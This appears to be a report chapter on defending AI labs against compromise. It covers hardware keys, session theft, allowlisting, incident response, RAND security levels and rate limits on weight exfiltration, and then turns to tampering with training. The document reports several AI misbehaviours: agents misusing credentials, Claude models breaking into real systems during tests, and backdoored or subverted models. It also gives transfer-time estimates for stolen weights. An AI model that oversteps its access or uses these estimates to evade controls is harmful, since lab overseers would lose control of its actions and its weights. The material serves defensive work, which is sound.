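A lab that delays every new release also delays repairs to flaws that attackers could exploit. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them.

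That is roughly 310 new vulnerabilities a day, or 2,200 in any seven days, of which attackers would exploit about 30. Most are in software that a given lab does not use. If one in a hundred affects the lab, and a fix comes out on the day each flaw becomes public, a strict seven-day wait would leave about 22 known flaws open at any time. Over a year, the lab would spend an extra week exposed to each of about 16 flaws that attackers exploit. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, and some of the 16 would be in features the lab never uses or on machines that outsiders can't reach. Even so, a rule with no exceptions could easily do more harm than good in a year with few malicious packages.

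The usual answer is to let security fixes skip the wait. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already do this by default. But an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so a lab should grant the exception based on an entry in an independent vulnerability database, not the release notes. Someone should then compare the new version with the old one, since a genuine fix is often only a few lines long, and test it in a sandbox before the mirror releases it to everyone.

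At half an hour each, 22 reviews a week would take 11 hours, a little over a quarter of one person's time. The lab should aim to review fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting on the same day. If it can't, it may be able to switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine until the fix is ready.

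## Securing laptops and accounts, and responding to a compromise

Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case has run the student's code on her work laptop, outside any sandbox, and the stranger now controls the machine. What he can do next depends on how the lab has set up its laptops and accounts. None of the usual controls would stop him completely, and several fit badly with the work of people who compile new software every day.

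### Login keys and fake sites

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in and touches to log in. When she registers it with a website, it creates a secret for that site alone. At each login, the key uses this secret to respond to a challenge from the site, and the browser ties the response to the site's address. A fake login page has a different address, so the key can't produce a valid response for it. TA419's fake page relayed the one-time codes that victims typed, but an employee using a hardware key doesn't type a code.

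The best-known evidence for these keys is an old report by KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that Google had required them for its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017. A spokesperson said the company had seen "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then. Google gave no figure for the earlier period, when staff used one-time codes, and it could count only the takeovers it knew about. Still, if Google noticed every takeover, the risk to each employee over those eighteen months was probably below one in 28,000, far lower than any phishing training has achieved.

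The keys are also cheap. A basic one cost $20 in 2018, so giving 1,000 staff two each would have cost $40,000. Lost keys are a harder problem than cost. If the help desk will reset a login after a phone call, or the login page still accepts a one-time code instead, an attacker can use either to get in without a key. Registering a spare key in advance removes most of the need for these fallbacks.

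Security keys also don't stop an attacker who persuades someone to approve the attacker's login on the genuine site, because the site's address is correct and the key works normally. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that abused legitimate sign-in procedures for cloud email in this way and took mail from at least eight organisations. A lab can switch off the sign-in procedures its staff don't need.

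### Why a stolen session defeats a strong login

After an employee logs in, the website gives her browser a session cookie, a small file that identifies her on every later page. Without it, she would have to touch her security key at every click. But anyone who copies an ordinary cookie to another computer can use her account without her password or key, because the site has already checked both.

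Malware on an engineer's laptop can copy cookies from the browser's files or memory. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) concluded in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. Their team at Google therefore tries to make the stolen cookie useless. A security chip in the laptop holds a private key that nobody can export, and the browser must prove it has access to this key whenever it needs a fresh cookie. The cookies expire quickly, so a thief with a copy soon loses access.

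Ackerman and colleagues reported a "significant reduction" in session theft but gave no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the protection was on by default for its business customers who use Chrome on Windows. Macs are getting it more slowly. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google had put his Mac in a comparison group without the feature. If a browser lacks support, the site falls back to an ordinary cookie without warning, so a lab should check that its laptops have the protection.

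Websites also have to adopt the system, and its developers are still extending it to single sign-on, where one login opens many services. Most large companies use single sign-on, so a lab may have a well-protected session with its login provider but ordinary cookies for its other services.

Labs can also make stolen sessions less useful by rejecting requests from unfamiliar networks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that blocks access to sensitive cloud resources from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. Neither this rule nor a device-bound cookie stops an attacker who works through the engineer's own laptop, since the requests come from the expected machine and network. But both controls force the attacker to keep using a machine that the lab can monitor and disconnect.

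Attackers can also steal login sessions without compromising a laptop. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, from a store of sessions. A lab may therefore have to cancel sessions after a break-in elsewhere, even if all its laptops are clean.

### Allowing only approved programs

Under allowlisting, a laptop runs only programs the lab has approved, so an engineer cannot run a fake video-meeting update, for example, even if she believes it is real. Allowlisting works well for staff who use the same programs all year.

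Allowing only approved programs to run works much less well for someone who writes software. Each time she compiles her code, she produces a new program that nobody can have approved yet. If 200 engineers each compile 20 times a day, the lab would have 4,000 new programs to approve daily. The lab can exempt the folder where engineers build their code, but malware can run from that folder too. Microsoft suggests that high-risk groups stop developer tools from running in download and temporary folders. That closes an obvious gap, but many installers and build tools use temporary folders, and some would stop working.

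Scripts are a larger gap. A Python script is a text file that the Python program reads and carries out. Machine learning engineers need Python, so the allowlist has to approve it, and allowlisting then checks only the Python program, not the scripts it runs. Much of the malware in the Contagious Interview campaign consists of scripts of this kind, and the student's code probably would too. Allowlisting may therefore miss the attack most likely to reach a research engineer.

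A lab can enforce a stricter list of allowed programs on laptops by moving development to remote machines. The engineer types on her laptop, but the code compiles and runs on a server that she can replace if something goes wrong, so the laptop needs few programs. The lab has to pay for the servers, and engineers have to put up with delays and can't work offline. An attacker on the laptop can still use her connection to the server, so the server's permissions matter as much as before.

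### Administrator rights

Someone with administrator rights can change almost anything on a laptop, including its security software. If the engineer has these rights permanently, any malware she runs may get them too. The Russian group's malware tried to block security updates on victims' machines, which is much easier with administrator rights.

Removing an engineer's administrator rights protects her laptop better than it protects the lab. Her ordinary account can still open her browser sessions, source code and access keys, so malware can steal them without becoming an administrator.

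Limiting administrator rights slows down engineers who install drivers, debug hardware or set up containers. Waiting a day for the help desk to type a password is infuriating, and a lab that requires it will soon have a long list of permanent exceptions. Granting the rights automatically for an hour, and recording the reason, avoids most of this. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes a 2024 plan to limit the privileges in its research tools to what is essential. There seem to be no published measurements of how much such limits improve security or slow researchers down.

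### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after an hour and is stolen at a random moment will work for another half an hour on average, while one forgotten in a settings file may work for years. Anthropic reported in February that its privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Microsoft advises developers to keep secrets in a vault, a protected store that provides them when needed, rather than in local files.

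Short-lived credentials offer little protection while malware is still on the machine, as the TanStack attack showed. Anthropic describes criminals who offered cheap access to AI models and gave customers a program that stole their credentials. When a victim reset a stolen account, the program collected the new session. Attackers also use a short-lived credential to create a longer-lived one, such as a new cloud key in the victim's account, which keeps working after the original expires.

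Long jobs are the main difficulty for a research team. A training run may last for weeks, and it can fail if an engineer's login expires partway through. The lab can give each job its own identity, with permission only to read its data and save its results. This takes work to set up, but it lets the security team suspend the engineer's account without stopping the run, which makes them more willing to do it.

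### Monitoring what devices do

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on a laptop and raises an alarm when that activity looks like an attack. It can detect a script that an allowlist let through. Microsoft recommends looking for code editors that suddenly start downloading and running other programs, and for scripts that search the whole disk for passwords.

Engineers' ordinary work can look similar to an attack. Installing a research project often means downloading and running several things in quick succession, and a coding agent may do this all day. If each of 500 laptops produces one false alarm a week and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time analysts. The team will want to silence the noisiest rules, which may be the ones that would have caught the student's code.

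Attackers also test their malware against the products that defenders use. The Russian group had AI agents that checked whether its malware was being detected, then rewrote and rebuilt it until security products no longer recognised it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, since a new detection rule used to force attackers into slow manual work. The argument is strongest for rules that recognise a particular file. A rule that looks for behaviour is harder to evade, because a program that steals saved passwords has to read them somehow. But a Chinese-speaking group in the same report found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, so a lab should also send each laptop's security records to a separate system, where an attacker who disables the software on the laptop cannot erase them.

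### Separate devices for sensitive work

An engineer could use one laptop for email, browsing and trying outside code, and another only for the training cluster. The student's malware would then land on a laptop with no access to the cluster. Of these controls, this one best separates the person an attacker can deceive from the systems the attacker wants.

The separation between the two laptops fails if, for example, an engineer e-mails herself a useful code fragment from the first to use on the second, or signs in to the same browser account on both. The lab can enforce part of the separation by letting only approved machines log in to the cluster. It should also watch for newly approved machines, because the Russian group registered its own devices with victims' organisations to keep its access.

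Giving each engineer two laptops costs money, but the daily annoyance is probably the bigger drawback. Someone who debugs a training run while reading a paper and talking to colleagues would switch machines every few minutes. A lab could reasonably require the second device only for the few people who can change training code or approve access to weights, and give everyone else a remote machine for running outside code.

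### What Anthropic has published about its devices

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists hardware keys, allowlisting, endpoint detection and response (EDR), session timeouts and company-configured laptops. Anthropic also monitors device health and controls which devices may connect.

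The report makes a fairly modest claim for these measures, that allowlisting and EDR together block "less sophisticated malware", and it lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as work still to do. It doesn't give the number of exceptions, which matters at a company full of programmers because an allowlist that exempted every research engineer would mainly protect staff in other departments, such as finance.

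Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and, in its risk report that month, called the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". The report still listed allowlisting, hardware keys and approved devices among the controls in use. In the July version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but warns that "specifics may change". Readers can therefore treat the 2025 list as a description of what the company did, but not as a promise to keep every control.

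Some flexibility is sensible, because a lab that replaces allowlisted laptops with remote machines may become safer even if it drops a listed control. But this flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to check the company.

### Three hours from a token to the whole cloud

Anthropic's September report provides the most useful public measure of how fast a lab must respond to a compromise. It describes criminals, probably affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, who used Claude in their break-ins. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

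Anthropic does not name the victim. It picked its cases because they were notable, so three hours is not an average. A spy who wants to stay hidden may move more slowly, but the security team can't tell at the start which kind of attacker it faces, so it should plan for a fast one.

A lab can easily waste three hours before it cuts off a compromised account. Suppose the engineer becomes suspicious after 90 minutes, spends 30 minutes finding out whom to tell, and waits 20 minutes for a reply. If the analyst then needs 40 minutes to get a manager's approval to suspend a senior researcher's access, the time is gone. Only monitoring can do much to shorten the first 90 minutes, but the lab can remove most of the remaining delay. It needs one well-known phone number, someone awake to answer it, and a rule that this person may disconnect any laptop and suspend any account without asking for approval.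 An engineer will lose half a day to a false alarm, and the lab should accept a fair number of those.

### The order of the response

The security team should isolate the engineer's laptop before resetting her passwords. Otherwise, she may log in again while malware is still running and hand the attacker the new session. EDR software can usually cut the laptop off from everything except the security team's own systems. The team shouldn't wipe it or switch it off yet, since its memory and files may show what the attacker did. The lab should lend her a clean laptop the same day so that the next person doesn't hesitate to report a compromise.

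Next the team cancels her keys and tokens and ends all her sessions, which a new password alone may leave open. They also look for anything the attacker has created, such as new cloud keys or device registrations. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts and temporarily restricted the release of new code. Such a restriction is disruptive, but it prevents an attacker from slipping a change into a product during the confusion.

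Revoking some credentials can disrupt legitimate users. Fully revoking OpenAI's Mac signing certificate, for example, would have blocked new downloads of its genuine applications. The company immediately arranged for Apple's systems to refuse approval to anything newly signed with the old certificate, and scheduled the full revocation for 12 June, a month after its announcement. A lab should plan how to handle such revocations before a compromise occurs.

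The team then traces what the account could reach. They start with its permissions, which show the worst case, and then use the logs to find out what was actually done with the account. They have to trace every key the engineer could read, including those she never used. One group in Anthropic's report used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the traffic appeared to come from the key's owner.

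With that list the lab can check whether anyone read the weights or changed the training code. For the weights, it checks the access records and looks for unusually large transfers, including from backup and test copies. To find changes, it compares the current training code, data, job settings and evaluation files with versions from before the compromise, and it reviews every change made under the engineer's name. OpenAI checked its published applications in a similar way and found no unauthorised changes. Restoring everything from a backup is not always safe, because an activist in Anthropic's report had tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. If the records are missing, the lab should treat the answer as unknown rather than assume that nothing was read or changed.

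The lab also has to tell its partners, and should do so before the investigation finishes. Cloud providers can block stolen credentials, and contractors can check their own systems. Partners may also know things the lab does not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but that access route had been open for several weeks.

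Other labs also need to know about a compromise. Anthropic's report describes a criminal group that was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. After breaking into one AI supplier, the group used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. It never got the model. A short message from the first victim on the first day would have given the others time to prepare.

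## Limiting who can reach model weights

An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop may keep that control for hours before the security team cuts off access. How much the attacker can take in that time depends largely on what the engineer's account could already reach. Segmentation means dividing systems and permissions so that one compromised person or device can reach little.

Suppose a stranger has tricked an engineer into giving him access to her account. If the lab doesn't restrict which systems her account can reach, he can open the storage servers and copy the model's weights to his own machine. In a segmented lab, he has to get past all of the following barriers. The engineer's account can start training jobs but can't open the storage that holds the finished model. A colleague has to approve each request to open it, and permission expires after a few hours. Approved users run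 the model through a tool that doesn't release the file, and the machines that hold the weights can't contact outside servers.

The barriers help much less if they share a weakness. If one administrator account controls the storage permissions, the approval system and the network rules, an attacker who takes over that account can switch off all three. From SL3 upwards, RAND therefore asks for independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because better-funded attackers are more likely to know of flaws that defenders haven't found.

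### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, researchers may copy a model to another internal server as long as the copy has the same protections as the original. From SL3, RAND wants the weights kept in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and public use. Staff cannot make more copies, because a thief needs only the worst-protected one. If the lab needs another full copy, for example for a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive.

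A lab can also reduce standing access, which is permission that stays in place instead of being granted for a task and then withdrawn. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

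Giving fewer people access to the weights lowers an attacker's chance of fooling at least one of them. At the 0.5 per cent chance per person used earlier, that chance falls from 99 per cent with 1,000 people to 39 per cent with 100 and about 10 per cent with 20. An attacker who prepares carefully for each target will do better, but a lab can also afford stronger protection for 20 people, such as separate laptops for sensitive work.

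Withdrawing access after each task further reduces an attacker's opportunity to reach the weights. If an engineer needs access for four hours a week, an attacker who takes over her account at a random moment has about a 2 per cent chance of finding that access active. But he can wait until she next uses it, or request it in her name.

Automated accounts are harder to restrict. A backup program or an AI agent may need to work at night, when nobody is there to touch a security key, so engineers tend to give it permanent credentials. Agents may also use credentials in ways their users did not intend, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in rare cases described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A lab can give each agent its own account with narrower permissions than its user's.

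### Approval by a second person

According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its protections, an employee who wants access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. An attacker who controlled an engineer's laptop would have to wait for her to touch her key, or trick her into it. He would also need a reason that convinces a colleague who may know what she is working on.

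Requiring a colleague to approve access to weights helps only if the colleague reads the request. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before its coding agent runs them, and the company concluded that this review "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that almost none of the commands are malicious, so people stop being careful. Approving access to weights is a more serious decision, but someone who sees 40 genuine requests a day will probably get careless too. Narrower tools can reduce the number of requests, which gives approvers more time for each one.

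Approval can also fail when a director makes the request, because a junior engineer may hesitate to question it. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that companies should give staff a way to intervene when the boss won't listen (Ma). Companies could do this by sending senior people's requests to the security team.

The same rule has to cover the code that controls access. If one person can change the approval system, an attacker with that person's account can remove the need for approval. At SL3, RAND asks that at least two people approve such changes, with no override. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and adopting it. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' devices could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight, before anyone else saw it.

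### Using a model without reading its file

Most staff who work with a model need to query it or train it further, and can do either without a copy of the weights. RAND describes three arrangements that would satisfy its Security Level 3 (SL3).

One way to limit access is to let staff use the weights only through functions that the security team has reviewed. Staff can send text to the model and get text back. Researchers can also send training examples and corrections, which change the weights without moving them off the server. The review takes skill, because a function that returns a single number from the weights looks harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly to copy the whole file.

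Another arrangement lets researchers run any code on a machine that holds the weights but limits how much data can leave it. This is far more flexible, but its safety depends on the limit. The third is a closed room of computers with no outside connections, where researchers can work freely with the weights but can't bring electronic devices in or out. RAND considered the room promising for the most demanding work, but expensive and hard to provide for many people.

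Labs that adopt these arrangements must change how people work. RAND noted that none of the three works with popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers), because that software reads the weights directly. A lab must rebuild these tools or move the people who use them into the closed room.

At SL4, the lab also protects the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing does this by decrypting the weights inside a sealed area of the chip and releasing only the model's response, so even someone with full control of the server can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was worth pursuing, but in 2024 RAND judged that it was not ready for everyday use on the graphics processors that run large models.

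### How long the theft would take

An attacker who tricks an engineer into giving him access to the model weights still has to copy them out of the lab. If the file is two terabytes, a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about 4.4 hours, so he could finish while the engineer sleeps. If the lab limits the connection to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days.

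Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic. At ten megabits a second, an attacker can copy 108 gigabytes a day, or 756 gigabytes between weekly reviews of outgoing traffic. The security team might still miss the theft if the same machines normally send out ten terabytes a day, because the stolen data would add only about 1 per cent. A low limit on all traffic makes an unusual transfer easier to see, and an automatic alarm that cuts the connection can stop it before the weekly review.

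The stranger may also not need all two terabytes. Labs often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work fairly well with four bits per weight, which would reduce the file to 500 gigabytes. Part of a model may be useful too. Many large models consist of separate components, only some of which are active for any given word, and RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows how well such a fragment would work in general, but a cautious lab should allow for the possibility that it would be useful.

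| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit version (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version (125 gigabytes) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 15 months |

Compression and partial theft can cut the time needed to copy out a two-terabyte model at ten megabits a second from 18.5 days to little more than one. To shrink the weights, the thief has to run his own code on them, which is another reason to control what code can run on them. RAND advises labs to set transfer limits on the assumption that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size. On that assumption, the security team would have less than two days to stop the same transfer.

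The last column is RAND's example limit for SL4, which is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For a two-terabyte model that is about 25 kilobits a second, roughly 400 times slower than the ten-megabit limit. SL4 also requires that hardware enforce the limit, for instance through cables that can't carry more, so that an attacker can't raise it by taking over a server.

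Such a low limit is hard to combine with a popular product, because 25 kilobits a second is enough for only around 500 words of text a second, and a service with many millions of users produces far more. The lab could spread the model over many separately limited installations, but each would hold another copy, and an attacker who controlled ten of them could take data ten times as fast. The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

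Limits on individual researchers also have to add up to a safe total. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping the yearly output of machines that run researchers' own code below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests that each researcher could have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with at most 50 such accounts. A thief with one account would need about ten years to take 125 gigabytes, but someone who controlled all 50 could do it in two and a half months. For a two-terabyte model, the allowances would add up to 30 per cent of the size of the weights each year. A lab should therefore set the total first and divide it among its researchers.

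Rate limits on outgoing data work only if the model is large. An attacker could copy out a capable 20-gigabyte model in 4.4 hours even at ten megabits a second. RAND acknowledged that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Blocking outbound traffic

A lab can go further and block all outbound traffic from machines that hold the weights, except to a list of approved destinations. Malware on such a machine then can't contact a server the attacker has rented. The lab has to choose the list carefully, because an attacker may have his own account with an approved storage service. Anthropic addresses this with a separate rule that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its control.

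Blocks can also fail through mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. The company had relied largely on that environment's settings, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The same kind of mistake could let a thief send weights out, although nobody was stealing weights in this case. For SL4, RAND recommends placing software beside the weights that constantly tries to contact the internet, so that the lab finds out when a block has stopped working.

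### What RAND asks at each level

The measures are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 would also have everything in the earlier columns. The percentages and headcounts are RAND's examples.

| Measure | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate, protected installations | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices built to hold weights |
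| People | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access; no permanent access | Closer vetting and monitoring of those with direct access | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, for a full copy | At least 24 hours to review changes to the code that controls access | Several people review anything that leaves the isolated network |
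| Interfaces | Reviewed functions, limited output or a closed room | Simple dedicated hardware for every outside connection | Outside connections to the isolated network only where the public service depends on them |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year where staff run their own code | A hardware limit of 5% a year on all connections | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |

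At SL5, the network is isolated so that nothing leaves automatically, and several people have to examine each transfer. These controls make SL5 stricter than its limit of 50 gigabytes a month suggests. That limit looks generous beside the SL4 limit, since it would let a 125-gigabyte fragment leave in two and a half months. RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

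The experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL3 measures are therefore the most settled part of the table, and a lab that is far short of them has little reason to wait for agreement on SL5.

### What labs say they do

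In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and described the limits as preliminary and experimental. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Before it could restrict the data leaving its systems, the company had to find out how it was leaving, and this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

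By February 2026 Anthropic also listed network segmentation and central monitoring among its main controls. It did not disclose the speed limit or the number of people with access, and for public safety reasons it withheld some details of the approval system. Publishing the exact limit would help a thief plan, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for a Claude model without it.

Anthropic began a larger security effort in early April 2026, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It gave three reasons: its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of AI agents had outgrown its old access controls, and it was building new infrastructure quickly. Anthropic reports that it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block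 all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to help. The company paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers worked on this for two to three months, the effort took roughly 25 to 40 person-years, not counting the researchers or the delayed products. Few companies would put that much work into something only for appearances.

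The changes correspond to what RAND asks for, particularly at SL3. But Anthropic did not say how many accounts kept standing access, and a cut from 1,000 to 500 would protect the weights much less than a cut from 100 to 20. The company was also explaining itself after a series of embarrassing incidents, so it had a reason to emphasise its efforts. However, it said that most of the work came before the July incidents and admitted that it had overlooked evaluations in that work.

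Other labs restrict access to parts of their offices. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI closes off some areas with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

Walls keep others from overhearing conversations and seeing screens, which helps prevent know-how from leaking. They do little against the stranger in the hypothetical case, who never visits the office, unless the lab also accepts connections to its most sensitive systems only from inside the closed area.

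### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, and the names of its two categories are easy to misread. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to these systems. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A trained spy in the sales department would therefore count as basic, while a careless researcher who can request access would count as sophisticated.

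ASL-3 covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, state operations aimed specifically at the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. In 2025 Anthropic's stated reason was that the model would not add much to the harm such states and groups could already do. In February 2026 it instead said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company began its larger security effort about two months later.

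RAND's SL3 sounds similar to Anthropic's standard but also covers employees who already work with the weights. A lab could meet Anthropic's standard and still be vulnerable to theft by one of these employees, who are among the people best placed to steal the weights.

The engineer in the hypothetical case trains models, so she can probably request access to weights and would count as a sophisticated insider. ASL-3 would not cover theft by her, but it would cover theft by a criminal gang that took over her laptop and used the same account. This distinction makes sense only if the gang is easier to stop. It may well be, because it lacks her security key and does not know which reasons for access her colleagues will accept. The difference shrinks if the gang quietly watches her for weeks and learns her habits.

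### The recording device at OpenAI

An OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is accused of getting around one of the lab's internal barriers to information by planting a listening device. He had worked there since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid the device behind a television in a room that executives used for confidential meetings. He was not allowed to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, roughly two days after it was installed.

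No court has ruled on these allegations. The engineer is charged with secretly recording conversations, not with stealing a model. In a later court filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Being approached about a job in one's own country is not in itself evidence of spying. A judge set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The engineer was free on bond by late November, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

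OpenAI dismissed the engineer and told ABC News it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That could mean the barriers around the weights worked, or that he never tried to get past them.

If the allegation is true, a rule about who could use the room did not keep out someone who already worked in the building. Segmentation therefore has to hold against staff as well as outsiders, which means enforcing the rule with locks and checking whether it works. It also has to cover both meeting rooms and files. RAND asks for regular searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and gives monthly searches as an example. Monthly searches would take about two weeks on average to find a device installed at a random time, so finding this one in two days was quick.

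Colleagues may notice warning signs before a search finds anything. RAND cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Many innocent employees also behave in ways that worry somebody, so the figure supports giving staff an easy way to report specific actions, such as entering a room without permission, but not general suspicion of colleagues.

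### The cost to research

Critics argue that these measures slow down the work that makes a lab worth protecting. If a training run fails at night, a researcher may need to inspect the model immediately. If the only person who can approve her request is asleep, thousands of expensive processors may sit idle until morning. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

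A lab can avoid some of these delays by having approvers on duty around the clock. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the conflict, because people who can work without reading the weights don't need permission to read them. This is convincing for people who use or fine-tune a model, but less so for interpretability researchers, whose tools would need rebuilding. Some of these researchers study whether a model is safe, so a lab that makes their work much harder may protect its weights but understand its model less well.

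Restricting access can also hide mistakes. If only 20 people can see how part of a system works, they may miss an error that someone else would have spotted. Such errors are common. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it used for reinforcement learning in spring 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so a lab can't assume that the first person to check something will be right.

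But those errors were in training tasks and their settings, which a lab can leave open to all its research staff while restricting access to the weights. It can also let them all see test results and observe the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were looking for signs of serious misbehaviour in its models at any given time, and much of that work requires only the ability to query the model. The objection is much stronger against compartmentalising know-how, which hides the code and designs.

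A lab can begin with the measures that inconvenience researchers least, such as deleting forgotten copies of the weights and removing permissions unused for months. Blocking outbound traffic from storage servers should also disturb few people, since these servers rarely need to contact the internet. The closed room and the strictest headcount limits can wait until the lab knows which tasks require the weights, and it can check the access logs to see who has been opening them.

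## Protecting training from tampering

An engineer who can't open the finished model's weights may still be able to change how the lab trains the next one. Her job routinely involves editing training code, adding data and adjusting the tasks a model learns from. An attacker who controls her laptop can make the same changes in her name.

Write access (permission to change something) can matter as much as read access. Copying a model leaves the lab's own version intact, but if someone tampers with a model during training, the lab may release it under its own name to millions of users who have no reason to distrust it.

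In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that companies and governments pay too little attention to tampering. Companies work hard to keep their services running because they lose money as soon as one goes down, and RAND's report gives them a framework for keeping weights secret. Banerjee and Aarne say nobody has produced an equivalent framework for preventing tampering.

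### What someone could change

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might show political bias in much of what it writes, or have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off. They also describe models that would pursue an attacker's aims without any trigger, but think current models aren't capable enough to do this.

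The table lists the main things someone with an engineer's permissions might alter. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the lab saves during training.

| What someone changes | Possible harm | When the lab might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns false information or a hidden behaviour | Often only after training, if at all |
| Training code and settings | Runs fail, waste computing time or produce a weaker model | At once if a run fails, much later if quality drops slightly |
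| Reward environments | The model learns to cheat or to pursue the wrong results | When its behaviour changes, perhaps on unrelated tasks |
| Saved checkpoints | The lab resumes training from a model that nobody approved, or releases it | When it compares the file with its records |

Accidents at Anthropic give some idea of how far such faults can spread. In spring 2026, the company found that several wrong settings had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

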